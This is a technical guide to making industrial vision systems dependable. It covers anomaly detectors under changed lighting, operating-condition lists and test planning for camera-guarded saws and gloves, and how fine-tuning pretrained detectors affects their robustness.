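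A new threshold would not have fixed this. Muhamath reports the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen defective part scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The detector's AUROC was 1.0 on clean pictures and fell to 0.73 when noise was added to both good and defective bottles, so in about one comparison in four a good bottle scored higher than a defective one. Any threshold that passed most of the good bottles would also have passed many defective ones. Pixel noise is not a lamp change, but it shows that a disturbance can make the scores of good and defective parts overlap as well as raise them.

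The plant in the example would have done better to restore the old lamp at once, or to photograph good parts under the new lamp and add their features to the memory. Adding them lowers the scores of good parts without changing the threshold, but the plant would still have to check that known defects score above it.

### Benchmarks with deliberate changes

For years, researchers compared anomaly detectors mainly on datasets with steady lighting and a fixed camera. Leading methods now reach an AUROC of 0.98 or more on MVTec AD, the best known of these datasets. *Industrial Anomaly Detection with Domain Shift* (2023) introduced AeBAD, a dataset of aircraft engine blades, to test detectors on good parts that look different from those in training.

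Later studies use the AeBAD-S version, which has 521 training images of good blades and 1,639 test images, 490 of good blades and 1,149 of defective ones. Some test images match the training conditions, and the rest have a different background, illumination or viewpoint. *SPARC* (Han, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites published results in which PatchCore scores 0.991 on MVTec AD but 0.710 on AeBAD-S.

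A good result on the older dataset, MVTec AD, is a poor guide to performance on the newer AeBAD-S. In a comparison in *NFAD* (Cao, Nghiem and colleagues, 2026), Dinomaly had the highest score on MVTec AD, 0.997, but scored 0.803 on AeBAD-S. MMR, the method introduced with AeBAD, scored 0.984 on MVTec AD and 0.846 on AeBAD-S. The gaps between datasets do not measure the effect of changed conditions alone, because the parts and defects also differ.

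*SuperAD* (2025), an entry in a competition on the MVTec AD 2 dataset, describes the dataset's eight inspection scenarios, each with at least four lighting conditions: regular, underexposed, overexposed and with additional light sources. An anomaly detector called MSFlow scored 51.1% lower at locating defects on the test set with mixed lighting than on the standard one. The score, AU-PRO, measures how much of each defect the detector marks, averaged over thresholds at which it wrongly marks at most a set share of the good pixels, here 5%.

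Published AUROC values can make an anomaly detector look more robust than it would be on a production line, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new lamp added 0.4 to every score, the AUROC would not change, but a plant with a fixed threshold might reject every part. A buyer should therefore also ask what share of good parts the detector rejects under each lighting condition, using the threshold set under the original lighting.

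The values also vary with the test set-up. Han and colleagues measured 0.641 for PatchCore on AeBAD-S, and Cao and colleagues list 0.685, compared with 0.710 in the earlier results. This spread of 0.07 is larger than some of the improvements reported for new methods.

### Separating a changed condition from a defect

Three methods from 2026 try to remove the effect of a changed condition from the features before the detector computes its score. They are SPARC (Han and colleagues), NFAD (Cao and colleagues) and ShiftSplit-AD (Muhamath). All three have been tested on AeBAD-S, but with different set-ups.

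| Method | Good images needed from the new condition | AUROC without it | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, added to PatchCore | 8 | 0.641 | 0.663 |
| SPARC, added to SubspaceAD, a newer detector | 8 | 0.736 | 0.881 |
| NFAD | none | 0.867 | 0.910 |
| ShiftSplit-AD | none | 0.678 | 0.729 |

**SPARC** needs between two and eight images from the new condition, all of parts that somebody has checked and found good. At each position in the image, it works out how the features of these parts differ from one another. Since all the parts are good, it treats those differences as harmless. It then removes them from every later image with the formula

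f_corrected = f − V Vᵀ (f − μ),

where f is the feature vector at that position, μ is its mean over the calibration images, and the columns of V are the directions in which those images differ. Eight images give at most seven such directions. For detectors with a memory, SPARC applies the same correction to the stored features.

SPARC detects only what varies among the calibration images. It can learn to remove reflections that change position from one part to the next. But if a new lamp changes all eight images in exactly the same way, the change becomes part of their mean, and SPARC does not remove it as a disturbance.

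On MVTec AD 2 and AeBAD-S together, SPARC raised the AUROC of seven detectors by an average of 0.138. Most of this gain came from MVTec AD 2, which contains several images of the same physical arrangement of parts under different lamps. A calibration image and a test image could therefore show the same parts. When Han and colleagues repeated the test without these overlaps, PatchCore's gain on MVTec AD 2 fell from 0.148 to 0.006, and the average gain across the seven detectors fell from about 0.18 to about 0.02. Parts on a production line are nearly always new, so the gain there will probably be closer to that measured without the overlaps.

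The correction can also remove signs of a defect, most obviously if a defective part is included in the calibration set. With one defective part among the eight, PatchCore's gain on MVTec AD 2 fell from 0.148 to 0.117. With three it was 0.026, and with four SPARC made the detector worse. SPARC can do harm even when all the parts are good. On a dataset without a deliberate change of conditions, it lowered the AUROC of one version of PatchCore from 0.905 to 0.742. SPARC also requires parts to lie in the same place in every image. Because calibration images from the old condition had almost no effect, somebody has to notice each change and collect good parts again.

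**NFAD** needs no images from the new condition. Cao and colleagues make copies of photographs of good parts, altering the brightness, contrast, colour temperature, shading or background. Both the original and the copy show the same part, so any difference between their features comes from the alteration. NFAD uses these differences to find the 32 directions, out of 768, in which the features change most.

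Its detector does not use a memory. A fixed "teacher" network computes the features of each image, and a "student" network learns to reproduce them for good parts. A large difference r between the two suggests a defect. NFAD removes the part of r that lies along the 32 directions:

r′ = r − V Vᵀ r.

The full method scored 0.910 on AeBAD-S. Without the filter, the same detector scored 0.867, already above the best competing method's 0.846. Filtering out the directions in which ordinary good images vary most raised the score to 0.905, and finding the directions from altered copies instead raised it to 0.910. The filter's gain also depended on the pretrained teacher, ranging from 0.003 to 0.20 across eight teachers.

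NFAD did worst on blades seen from a new viewpoint, scoring 0.860, compared with 0.917 under changed illumination and 0.956 with a changed background. None of the artificial alterations imitates a change of viewpoint or a new part variant, so these results give little reason to expect that NFAD will accept a new variant.

Cao and colleagues also measured how much of the defect signal their filter removes. On AeBAD-S, 42% of the squared length of r lay along the 32 directions for both defective and good patches, compared with about 4% that would be expected for random directions. Direction therefore cannot be used to separate defects from lighting changes. The filter works because it shrinks r by about the same proportion in both kinds of patch, and the contrast between them changed by less than 5%. On MVTec AD, the share was higher for defective patches (46%) than for good ones (39%). The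 AUROC did not fall there, but a faint defect that looks like a change of shading could disappear. To show where a defect is, NFAD uses a gentler filter that does not alter the most localised directions.

**ShiftSplit-AD** works on each test image separately and needs nothing from the new condition. It rests on the idea that a lamp affects most of the image in related ways, while a defect affects a few patches. Muhamath takes the difference between each patch and its nearest match in the memory, arranges these differences in a table R with one row per patch, and splits the table into two parts:

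R ≈ L + S.

L holds patterns that many patches share, and S holds large differences in only a few patches. The detector then scores S alone.

Scoring S alone raised the AUROC on AeBAD-S by 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.081). But for the defect type the dataset calls breakdown, the AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.780. On four kinds of parts photographed under unchanged conditions, the average fell from 0.989 to 0.913. Muhamath attributes such losses to defects that also form broad, related patterns and so end up in L. A large stain can cover many patches, while a lamp's reflection may cover only a few. Muhamath advises against scoring S alone by default and suggests it mainly for cases where images of good parts show that changed conditions are causing false alarms.

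For a plant with a new lamp, NFAD has the strongest published result without new images, and SPARC may help if parts vary within the lot. Either could also make the system miss some real defects. A drop in false rejects could just mean that the system has become less sensitive, so the plant should photograph known defective parts under the new lamp and check that the system still rejects them.

### Choosing a model that leaves clean boards alone

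False alarms can also come from how a developer chooses between versions of a model, as Li, Wang and Wang (2026) argue for circuit boards in *Cross-Scenario Industrial Defect Detection via Domain-Robust Training and Metric-Aligned Selection*. They entered a competition in which a detector trained on boards from a few production settings had to find defects on boards from others. The competition scored how well each entry located defects, classified them, and told clean boards from defective ones.

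Li and colleagues used Ultralytics software, which keeps the saved model version with the highest validation score. That score depends mostly on mAP@0.5:0.95, and they argue that it favours versions that locate defects precisely but may raise too many false alarms on clean boards once conditions change.

mAP doesn't measure how false detections are spread across boards. In an invented example, a detector draws 100 false boxes on 1,000 clean boards. If all 100 lie on two boards with an odd reflection, the plant wrongly rejects two boards. If they lie on 100 different boards, it rejects 100. As long as the boxes have the same scores, the mAP is the same in both cases because it pools the boxes from all images.

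Li and colleagues replaced the usual selection score with one based 40% on estimated screening performance. They also averaged the weights of several good versions of the model instead of keeping a single one. On their own validation images, a model trained for up to 600 passes through the data scored 0.819 for locating defects and 0.629 for screening. One trained for up to 2,000 passes scored slightly higher for locating defects (0.826) but much lower for screening (0.543). A developer who compared only the location scores would have picked the longer-trained model.

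This supports the claim that the two abilities can diverge, but it does not show that the new selection score is better. Li and colleagues used that score to select both models and did not report a version selected by mAP. Their screening estimate fell from 0.629 to 0.602 when they switched off the averaging, but that drop measures only the benefit of averaging. The estimate is also based on precision and recall for individual boxes, so it does not count how many clean boards the model rejects.

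Their validation images were also a poor guide to performance in new production settings. On the competition's hidden test boards, the longer-trained model's score for locating defects dropped from 0.826 to 0.489, while its screening score rose from 0.543 to 0.696. A plant can check screening more directly by running a few hundred clean boards from each production setting through every candidate model, at its intended threshold, and counting the boards with at least one box. It also needs to run boards with known defects and count how many each model misses, because a model that never draws a box would pass the first check.

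## Listing the operating conditions and finding the missing ones

The operating conditions list records the conditions the supplier meant the system to handle. A plant has to know these before it can tell whether a new glove or lamp is a problem.

In ordinary software, engineers write down what the program must do and test it against that specification. Nobody can write an exact description of what a person looks like in an image. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, points out that in machine learning the training data therefore take the place of the specification. A list of operating conditions gives those data a structure, so that the developer can work out which photographs to collect, the tester can see which conditions need separate test results, and the buyer knows what the supplier has promised.

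### Factors and levels

A list consists of factors, the things that can vary, and levels, the values each factor can take. "Hand covering" is a factor, and "cut-resistant glove" is one of its levels. For the dimension saw, Steckhan and colleagues sort the factors into four dimensions: actors, activities, environment and sensors. Their tool SemProbe uses the levels to generate test images.

They adapted this structure from ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023). The standard doesn't cover basic test procedures for each condition or how to monitor the conditions in use. Fraunhofer IKS's *How to ensure safe operating conditions around robots?* explains that factories have no equivalent standard yet because industrial applications differ too much. Fraunhofer IKS researchers are trying out language models to draft lists of operating conditions, but someone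 who knows the plant still has to check the drafts.

A short list for an invented saw might look like this:

| Dimension | Factor | On the list | Outside the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | Bare hands | All skin tones, with or without tattoos, rings or dust | Bandaged fingers |
| Actors | Gloves | Yellow glove A and grey glove B, by article number, new or worn | Every other glove |
| Actors | Sleeves | Bare forearm, work jacket | Loose cuffs that cover the fingers |
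| Activities | Task | Feeding and positioning boards, removing offcuts | Changing the blade |
| Activities | Hand speed | Up to 2 m/s | Anything faster |
| Activities | Visibility | At least half of the hand visible from above | Hand under the workpiece |
| Environment | Light on the table | 300 to 1,000 lux from the installed lamps | Direct sun, failed lamp |
| Environment | Dust | Table markings still visible | Table markings covered |
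| Environment | Workpiece | Bare wood, plywood, white laminate | Mirrors, polished metal |
| Sensors | Camera | Model, lens and position as at acceptance | Camera moved or replaced |
| Sensors | Lens | Wiped at the start of the shift | Visible film of dust |

Each entry in the right-hand column needs an instruction. If the list doesn't cover bandaged fingers, a joiner with a plaster on his thumb has to know that he can't rely on the camera.

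The levels should be precise enough for two people to agree on them. A tester can use a light meter to set 300 to 1,000 lux, but "normal lighting" is too vague to reproduce. Kurzidem and colleagues give every entry for their robot cell numerical limits where possible, and the assumptions behind them. One entry sets a walking speed of 1,600 mm/s and a limb speed of 2,000 mm/s for all staff the safety function must protect.

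Some entries depend on each other. Altendorf's *HAND GUARD* (2022), a brochure for a camera-guarded saw, also gives a maximum hand speed of 2 m/s and a maximum blade-lowering time of a quarter of a second. A hand at that speed can travel half a metre while the blade goes down, so the speed is safe only if the camera watches a large enough area. *Sicherheitsvorrichtungen an Formatkreissägen* (2023), from BG BAU, the accident insurer for the German building trade, gives this saw's monitored area as 1,558 by 1,262 mm. A plant that moves the camera closer to the table changes both the monitored area and the safe hand speed.

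The developer can then compare the list with the images by writing an image count beside each level. The real photographs that Bhardwaj and colleagues used contain no jewellery or tattoos, so two of the bare-hand conditions in the specimen list above would have no real images. This gap would be visible in the counts but not in the total of more than 12,000 images.

### 23,040 combinations

Counting the examples at each level can still miss gaps in how the levels combine. Kurzidem and colleagues warn of a dataset in which all the good examples come from bright daytime and all the bad ones from the night. Every level is present, but two of the four combinations are missing, so a model could learn to classify by the light instead of the object.

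The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose a plant lists 8 glove colours, 4 sleeve types, 4 lighting states, 3 levels of dust, 6 workpiece materials and 10 hand poses:

8 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 10 = 23,040.

Adding bare hands as a ninth level of the first factor raises the total from 23,040 set-ups to 25,920. At five minutes each, the original 23,040 would take 1,920 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

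Pairwise testing is a common way to reduce the number of tests. The tester chooses combinations so that every pair of levels from two different factors appears at least once. With six factors, each test covers 15 of the 492 pairs. But the 8 glove colours and 10 poses alone form 80 pairs, and each test can cover only one of them, so the plan needs at least 80 tests. Running 80 tests would take less than seven hours.

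Pairwise testing finds failures that need two conditions at once, such as a white glove on a white board, but it can miss a failure that needs three. In the invented scoring example used earlier for the glove, a bare hand had a total z of 2.6 and a score of 0.93. Suppose dust, dim light and an unusual pose each lower z by 1.0. Any one of them lowers the score to 0.83 and any two lower it to 0.65, so the detector still finds the hand at a threshold of 0.5. All three together lower the score to 0.40, and the detector misses the hand.

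The list contains 3,556 such triples. Each test covers 20 of them, so 80 tests cover at most 1,600, or 45%. Covering them all would take at least 8 × 10 × 6 = 480 tests.

Testing every combination of only the most harmful factors takes fewer tests than testing every combination of all factors. When Steckhan and colleagues painted single changes into images of the saw, recall fell by 0.39 with heavy sawdust, 0.27 with cut-resistant gloves, 0.20 in low light and 0.01 with motion blur. Painted images may exaggerate these losses, so their order is only a first guide. This order suggests testing every combination of glove, dust and lighting, which takes 8 × 3 × 4 = 96 tests, only 16 more than the pairwise minimum. Each glove then appears in 12 tests, enough to combine it with all ten poses.

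Pairwise coverage also gives little information about how often the detector fails. In a plan of exactly 80 tests, each glove colour appears ten times. If each test is one image and the detector misses one in ten hands in blue gloves, it has a 35% chance of detecting all ten blue-gloved hands. No plan covers a factor that is missing from the list, so if nobody thought of bandages, the tester can run all 23,040 combinations without photographing a bandaged hand.

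### What a buyer can learn from "suitable gloves"

Readers of a published test description rely on its wording to know which conditions were tested. For example, in 2019 BGHM, the accident insurer for the German wood and metal trades, asked IFA, the research institute of the German accident insurers, to evaluate a camera system for dimension saws. IFA's summary (2024) names five factors varied in the function tests: skin colour, soiled skin, tattoos, lighting and hand position. Neither the summary nor the German original, *KI-basiertes Assistenzsystem für Formatkreissägen* (IFA, 2023), mentions gloves.

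Gloves may still have been tested. IFA describes the function tests as one of the main parts of a longer examination, and the two-page summary may leave out factors in the full test report.

In its press release *HAND GUARD* (2026), the manufacturer Altendorf claims that the system recognises "suitable gloves", and an article that Altendorf republished in 2022 uses nearly the same phrase. Computer Bild's *Intelligent tool prevents accidents at work* (2022) describes a system that detects hands with or without gloves. The trade magazine Furniture Production printed both "specified gloves" and "with and without gloves" in the same article. The 2022 brochure gives materials, hand speeds and blade diameters but does not mention gloves.

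| Wording | What a buyer can learn | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Five tested factors, without gloves | An outside body varied these five; gloves remain open | Does the full test report cover gloves, and which ones? |
| "Suitable gloves" | Some gloves may be unsuitable | Who decides, and by what test? |
| "Specified gloves" | A list of gloves should exist | Which article numbers and colours does it contain? |
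| "With and without gloves" | The supplier claims some ability with gloves | Will the supplier put "any glove" in the contract? |

None of these phrases includes a recall. A more useful promise would give one for each glove, named by article number.

The buyer also needs to know which version of the system the answers refer to. IFA completed its tests by May 2022. Since August 2025, Altendorf has delivered a newer generation with an expanded AI database, which the company credits with fewer unintentional activations. The newer model may be better, but a less sensitive model would also stop less often, so the buyer should ask for glove test results for the version on offer.

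According to IFA, the system does not learn during operation. Furniture Production says the system continues to learn, which might lead a plant to expect it to adapt to a new glove.

### Finding the missing factors

The people who write the first list usually know the machine well but see it under only some of its operating conditions. One of them should watch it on every shift, including during cleaning and maintenance, and again when the season changes. Low winter sun may reach the table, and on the night shift someone may have switched off half the lamps. Temporary workers may bring their own gloves. Photographs from the machine's camera are more useful than notes, because a reflection that a person hardly notices may fill half the image.

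Purchasing records show which gloves, sleeves and lamps the plant bought, including substitutes bought when the usual product was out of stock. The safety department may also have a record of gloves in its risk assessments. DGUV (2020), the umbrella body of the German accident insurers, calls for a detailed risk assessment before a plant chooses protective gloves for work at a machine. Its advice mainly concerns metal-mesh gloves but largely applies to other gloves. If a glove appears in that assessment but not in the operating conditions list, the list is incomplete.

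Near-miss logs can reveal conditions that nobody imagined. Scott Automation's *Why Body Sensing is Essential for Band Saw Safety* quotes a customer's account of an accident at a meat bandsaw protected by a camera that detects gloves and a sensor that stops the blade on contact with skin. An operator was cutting rib cages with his hand underneath the meat, where the camera could not see it, and the blade cut the tip of his little finger before the contact sensor stopped it. Scott sells the saw and uses the story to advertise the sensor, but a hand under the workpiece is a real enough condition to add to a list. An accident log that recorded only "minor cut, little finger" would not have revealed it.

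Guide words help when the plant has no incidents to learn from. Engineers use them in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a group applies a fixed set of words to each part of a process and asks what could happen. For "glove", the results might be:

- "no": one glove on and one off
- "more": two pairs worn on top of each other
- "part of": a glove with the fingertips cut off
- "as well as": a wristwatch over the cuff
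- "other than": a rag wrapped around the hand

Some of these will be too far-fetched to test, but deciding that takes a minute each.

Kurzidem and colleagues looked for weaknesses by running typical detectors on scenes likely to make them fail. In their robot cell, the dangerous cases fell into three groups: people partly hidden, for instance by a box they were carrying; unusual poses, such as bending down to tie a shoe; and unexpected clothing, such as a fire-protection suit. When they find a new difficulty, they collect more images of it, and if the difficulty affects safety, they recommend adding it to the list of operating conditions. They also recommend keeping a library of such conditions so that the next project can start from it.

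If the plant already has many labelled images, software can search the misses for something they have in common. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) deals with slice discovery, which looks for coherent groups of images on which a model does badly. A group of missed hands in white gloves would suggest adding white to the glove colours on the list. The software can't find a condition that nobody has photographed.

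### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

A plant can also let recordings define the conditions. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, from the German Aerospace Center, treat each recorded situation as a point x whose coordinates are measured values. At a saw, these might be brightness and hand speed. Around every recorded point xᵢ, the method places a bell-shaped function:

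αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ)).

Its value is 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 further away. The matrix Σᵢ sets the width of the bell, which the method calculates from the distances between neighbouring points. The bells then combine into one score for any condition x:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A condition counts as inside if α(x) reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set this threshold on held-out recordings so that only a chosen share of valid conditions, such as 10%, should fall outside. If some recordings show conditions that the system must not handle, the method narrows the nearby bells until α(x) is low enough at those points.

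Suppose a plant has recordings at 300 and 400 lux, the bell curve centred on each has a standard deviation of 100 lux, and the threshold is 0.5. At 350 lux, each curve has a value of 0.88 and the combined score is 0.99, so the condition is inside. At 700 lux, the combined score is 0.01, so the condition is outside.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose permitted conditions they already knew. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method classified as permitted were in fact permitted. But with the threshold set for 10%, it identified only 59% of the permitted conditions for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The recordings did not cover large areas of the permitted conditions.

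A plant can check a list that experts wrote against the region derived from its recordings. If a condition is on the list but outside the region, the plant needs more images of it. If a condition is in the recordings but not on the list, somebody must decide whether to allow it. The method can't make that decision, because the region also includes unsafe conditions that were recorded, such as operators habitually reaching across the running blade.

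The results also show that a list giving each factor its own minimum and maximum can include conditions that should be excluded. Christensen and colleagues excluded one region from the permitted conditions and drew a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes, around the remaining data. The hull wrongly included 55% of the test points from the excluded region, compared with 4% for their method. Separate ranges would include at least as many of those points, because the hull always fits inside them.

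The main difficulty with gloves is that the method works only with measured values. If the recordings contain brightness and hand speed but not glove colour, the method treats a blue glove and a yellow one at the same brightness and speed as the same point. It can find gaps between known factors, but people still have to think of the factors.

### When the glove supplier changes

A list that was complete in spring may be incomplete by autumn because the purchasing department switched to a cheaper glove. The plant should treat this as a change to the safety system, even if the new glove has the same protection rating. Someone has to compare the new glove with the list before it reaches the storeroom, test a few pairs at the saw, and add it to the list or send it back. The plant has to keep enough of the old gloves to last until this is done.

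Fraunhofer IESE's *ODD Change Management* describes research on linking each operating condition to the safety documents that depend on it. At the saw, the entry for a glove would point to its training images, its test results, the risk assessment and the operator's instructions. When the glove changes, the person responsible would be able to see which of these to review.

| Change | Who learns of it first | What to test again |
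|---|---|---|
| Glove model, colour or supplier | Purchasing | Recall on the new glove, over light and dark workpieces |
| Lamp type or position | Maintenance | Hands or known defects under the new light, at the current threshold |
| Part variant or material | Production planning | Good parts and known defects of the new variant |
| Camera, lens or mounting | Maintenance | All listed conditions |
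| Model or software version | Supplier | All listed conditions, including those that passed before |

The record should also include the threshold, so that nobody leaves it raised when an old lamp returns.

The purchasing department will not notice every change. A manufacturer may alter the dye without changing the article number, gloves fade in the wash, and workers bring their own. Staff should therefore put a pair from the current stock under the camera at fixed intervals, even when nobody has reported a change.

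### Allowing only one glove

A plant can restrict the conditions at the machine instead of extending the list. Fraunhofer's *Autonomous Systems on a Leash* explains that narrower operating conditions make it easier to ensure that the system handles everything it may encounter. Approving one glove instead of eight cuts the number of combinations from 23,040 to 2,880. The minimum number of pairwise tests falls only from 80 to 60, because the 10 poses and 6 materials still form 60 pairs.

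Some makers of meat bandsaws already use glove colour to detect the operator's hands. *Guardian Operator Safety Bandsaws*, a page by the dealer Cutting Edge Services, describes four cameras that watch the blade for a glove of one specific colour. On the website of the trade fair Anuga FoodTec, Scott describes a system that also tracks the colour of the operator's glove. A colour that rarely occurs in meat or on the machine is easier to detect than hands in general, but a camera that looks only for that colour may ignore a bare hand or one in a glove of another colour.

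A rule requiring the approved glove works only if everyone follows it. Suppose 20 people use the saw each day and each forgets the approved glove on one day in a hundred. If they forget independently, somebody wears the wrong glove on about 18% of days, or almost once every working week. Visitors, trainees and maintenance staff are the least likely to know the rule, and a stock shortage can force everyone to break it at once.

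Banning gloves would further simplify the camera's task, and there may be other good reasons to do it. SawStop's *Will the safety system work if I wear gloves whilst cutting?* tells users of its contact-sensing saws not to wear gloves, because the blade can catch the glove and pull the hand in. Bhardwaj and colleagues, however, describe gloves as mandatory protective equipment at workstations. The plant has to settle its glove policy in its risk assessment before it writes the list. It should not ban gloves merely because the detector can't find them, since workers may need them for rough timber or sharp-edged panels and will probably put them on anyway.

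The machine can enforce part of the rule. The saw that IFA examined has a start-up test that keeps the blade from starting until the system detects both of the operator's hands. The saw probably wouldn't start for a worker in gloves that the system can't recognise. The test does not help if he changes gloves after starting, or if the gloves are visible against the empty table but blend into the next board.

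Even a plant that approves only one type of glove should test the detector on several forbidden types and on bare hands. If the detector misses these, an operator who forgets the approved pair is protected only by the blade guard, which the saw must keep because IFA classed the camera as an assistance system.

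## Choosing a pretrained detector

Once a plant knows its operating conditions, it needs a detector that can cope with them. Hardly any developers train one from scratch. Most download a model already trained on a large general dataset and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own photographs. This approach is called transfer learning. Bhardwaj and colleagues, for instance, started from pretrained YOLOv8n weights when they trained detectors for the dimension saw.

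### From everyday photographs to hands

Many downloadable detectors are trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 categories. These include "person" but not "hand", so a detector trained only on COCO can't be used to detect hands near a saw.

The detector's backbone, a deep stack of layers, turns pixels into features. Its early layers respond to edges, colours and simple textures, and the later ones to larger shapes. An output layer then converts the features at each place in the image into a score for each category. The developer replaces this output layer with a new one that has random weights. If a detector had 100 features at each place and 80 categories, the old layer would contain 80 × 100 weights and 80 offsets, or 8,080 numbers. The new layer, with "hand" as its only category, would contain 101.

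Next, the developer trains the detector on perhaps a few thousand labelled factory photographs. In full fine-tuning every layer can change, though usually in small steps. The backbone can already pick out edges and shapes, so the photographs mainly have to teach the new layer which features indicate a hand. Sometimes far fewer photographs are enough. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Faster R-CNN, an older and widely used detector, on 185 photographs covering 22 object classes. It reached an mAP of 0.85 on other photographs from the same dataset.

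The backbone's strengths and gaps also depend on the photographs it was trained on. COCO shows people in far more places, clothes and lighting than any saw dataset, which should help with unlisted conditions. But its everyday photographs probably include few cut-resistant gloves seen from above through sawdust.

The variety of the training images seems to affect robustness more than their labels do. *Robust Onion* (2026) tests open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt describes, on noisy images. Fine-tuning on COCO had nearly the same effect on robustness as fine-tuning on LVIS, which has different labels for the same photographs. With few exceptions, detectors with similar backbones were also similarly robust, even when the rest of their design differed. A buyer therefore learns more from a detector's backbone and training images than from its name.

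### How fine-tuning can damage useful features

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of photographs can spoil features that would have handled an unseen glove. The standard explanation comes from *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022), which analyses a simplified two-layer network made up of a feature extractor and an output layer. The following example applies the paper's reasoning to invented numbers.

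Suppose the pretrained network has a single feature, h = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, where x₁ measures how much an object looks like bare fingers and x₂ measures how much it looks like fingers in fabric. Pretraining has set b₁ and b₂ to 1, so the feature responds equally to bare and gloved fingers. The output layer multiplies h by v, and the correct output for any hand is 2. A bare hand has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and a gloved hand has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. All the plant's training photographs show bare hands.

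1. The new output layer starts with v = 0, so the output for a bare hand is 0, which is too low.
2. Training raises v. Once v is above zero, a larger b₁ also reduces the error, so training raises b₁ as well.
3. The adjustment to b₂ is proportional to x₂. Since x₂ is 0 in every training photograph, b₂ stays at 1.
4. Training ends when v × b₁ = 2. With very small steps, this happens at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60.

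The bare hand now gets the correct output of 2, but the gloved hand gets only 1.25 × 1 = 1.25. With a threshold of 1.5, the network would miss the gloved hand.

| What the developer trains | v | b₁ | b₂ | Output, bare hand | Output, gloved hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Everything at once | 1.25 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Output layer first, then everything | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

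Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. Stopping the training early doesn't prevent it. In the example, the output for the gloved hand equals v, which rises from 0 to only 1.25, well short of 2. Training the output layer first helps because little error remains by the time the other layers are allowed to change. Kumar and colleagues found that the features in real networks then changed 10 to 100 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning.

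On ten image-classification datasets with a distribution shift, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on familiar images and 59% on shifted ones. Training only the output layer averaged 83% and 66%. Training the output layer first and then the whole network beat full fine-tuning by about 1 percentage point on familiar images and 10 on shifted ones.

This result depends on good pretrained features and a large shift. With a weaker pretrained model, or test images close to the training images, full fine-tuning could do better. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite ranking across seven fine-tuning methods and six training domains. Training only the output layer was the least robust method on shifted images, at 61%, and full fine-tuning was the most robust, at 73%. A supplier who says the backbone was frozen has therefore not shown that the system will cope with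 a new glove.

### What detectors lose

Detection is harder than classification because the model also has to place a box. Bui and colleagues looked for similar damage in four detectors. They fine-tuned each on a small dataset, then tested it on COCO photographs containing 21,861 objects from categories that were not labelled in the small dataset. For each object, they checked whether any of the detector's 300 top-ranked boxes still overlapped it by at least 0.5, regardless of the box's label.

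| Detector | Other objects boxed before | Other objects boxed after | Loss at a stricter overlap of 0.7 | mAP on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 95.1% | 85.1% | 17.7 points | 0.85 |
| OWLv2 (open-vocabulary) | 98.0% | 78.0% | 52.2 points | 0.80 |
| RF-DETR | 98.5% | 97.2% | 5.1 points | 0.91 |
| YOLOX | 92.1% | 82.3% | 12.9 points | 0.81 |

Every detector did well on its new task but got worse at boxing everything else. Much of the loss occurred because the detectors still produced the boxes but ranked them too low. When Bui and colleagues increased the number of boxes kept by the fine-tuned Faster R-CNN from 300 to 3,000, it recovered about 70% of the loss at an overlap of 0.5. Similarly, a detector can produce a box for a blue glove but score it below the confidence threshold.

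An acceptance test on the plant's own images can't show this loss, because those images contain none of the affected objects. Choosing the version with the best mAP may even increase the loss. In pairs of YOLOX versions, the one with the higher mAP on the new task was better at boxing other objects only 12 to 21% of the time. For RF-DETR, mAP barely predicted which version was better at boxing other objects.

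These results apply most directly to objects outside the label set, such as a push block that an operator starts using at the saw. They apply less directly to a blue glove, because the hand inside it still belongs to a labelled class. Medeiros, Belal and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to the glove in *WiSE-OD*. They fine-tuned COCO detectors on infrared images and tested them on infrared images with 14 artificial disturbances, such as noise, blur, fog and altered contrast.

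In one of their two datasets, the task was to find pedestrians in surveillance images. The table gives the mAP@0.5 of Faster R-CNN.

| Version | Undisturbed images | Average over 14 disturbances | Altered brightness | Altered contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO weights, no fine-tuning | 0.712 | 0.410 | 0.418 | 0.475 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.937 | 0.564 | 0.354 | 0.000 |
| Frozen backbone | 0.918 | 0.710 | 0.715 | 0.515 |
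| Output layers first, then everything | 0.922 | 0.700 | 0.765 | 0.489 |
| Equal mix of COCO and fine-tuned weights | 0.961 | 0.751 | 0.821 | 0.106 |

Full fine-tuning improved the average score but destroyed the detector's ability to handle altered contrast. Under that condition, the COCO detector, which had trained only on ordinary colour photographs, scored 0.475, while the fine-tuned detector scored zero. The fine-tuned detector's score of 0.937 on undisturbed images did not reveal this loss.

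Fine-tuning can also leave a detector prone to false alarms. *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) tests detectors fine-tuned on only a few examples. Every fine-tuning method performed worse when the test set also included images from other domains that contained no target object. The detectors tended to be overconfident on these images, which would cause false stops at a saw.

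### Freezing, staged training and averaging

Mixing the weights from before and after fine-tuning needs no further training. For each weight, the developer calculates

θ = (1 − λ) × θ_before + λ × θ_after.

If a weight was 0.40 before and 0.80 after, λ = 0.5 gives 0.60. The result is a single model that runs as fast as either original.

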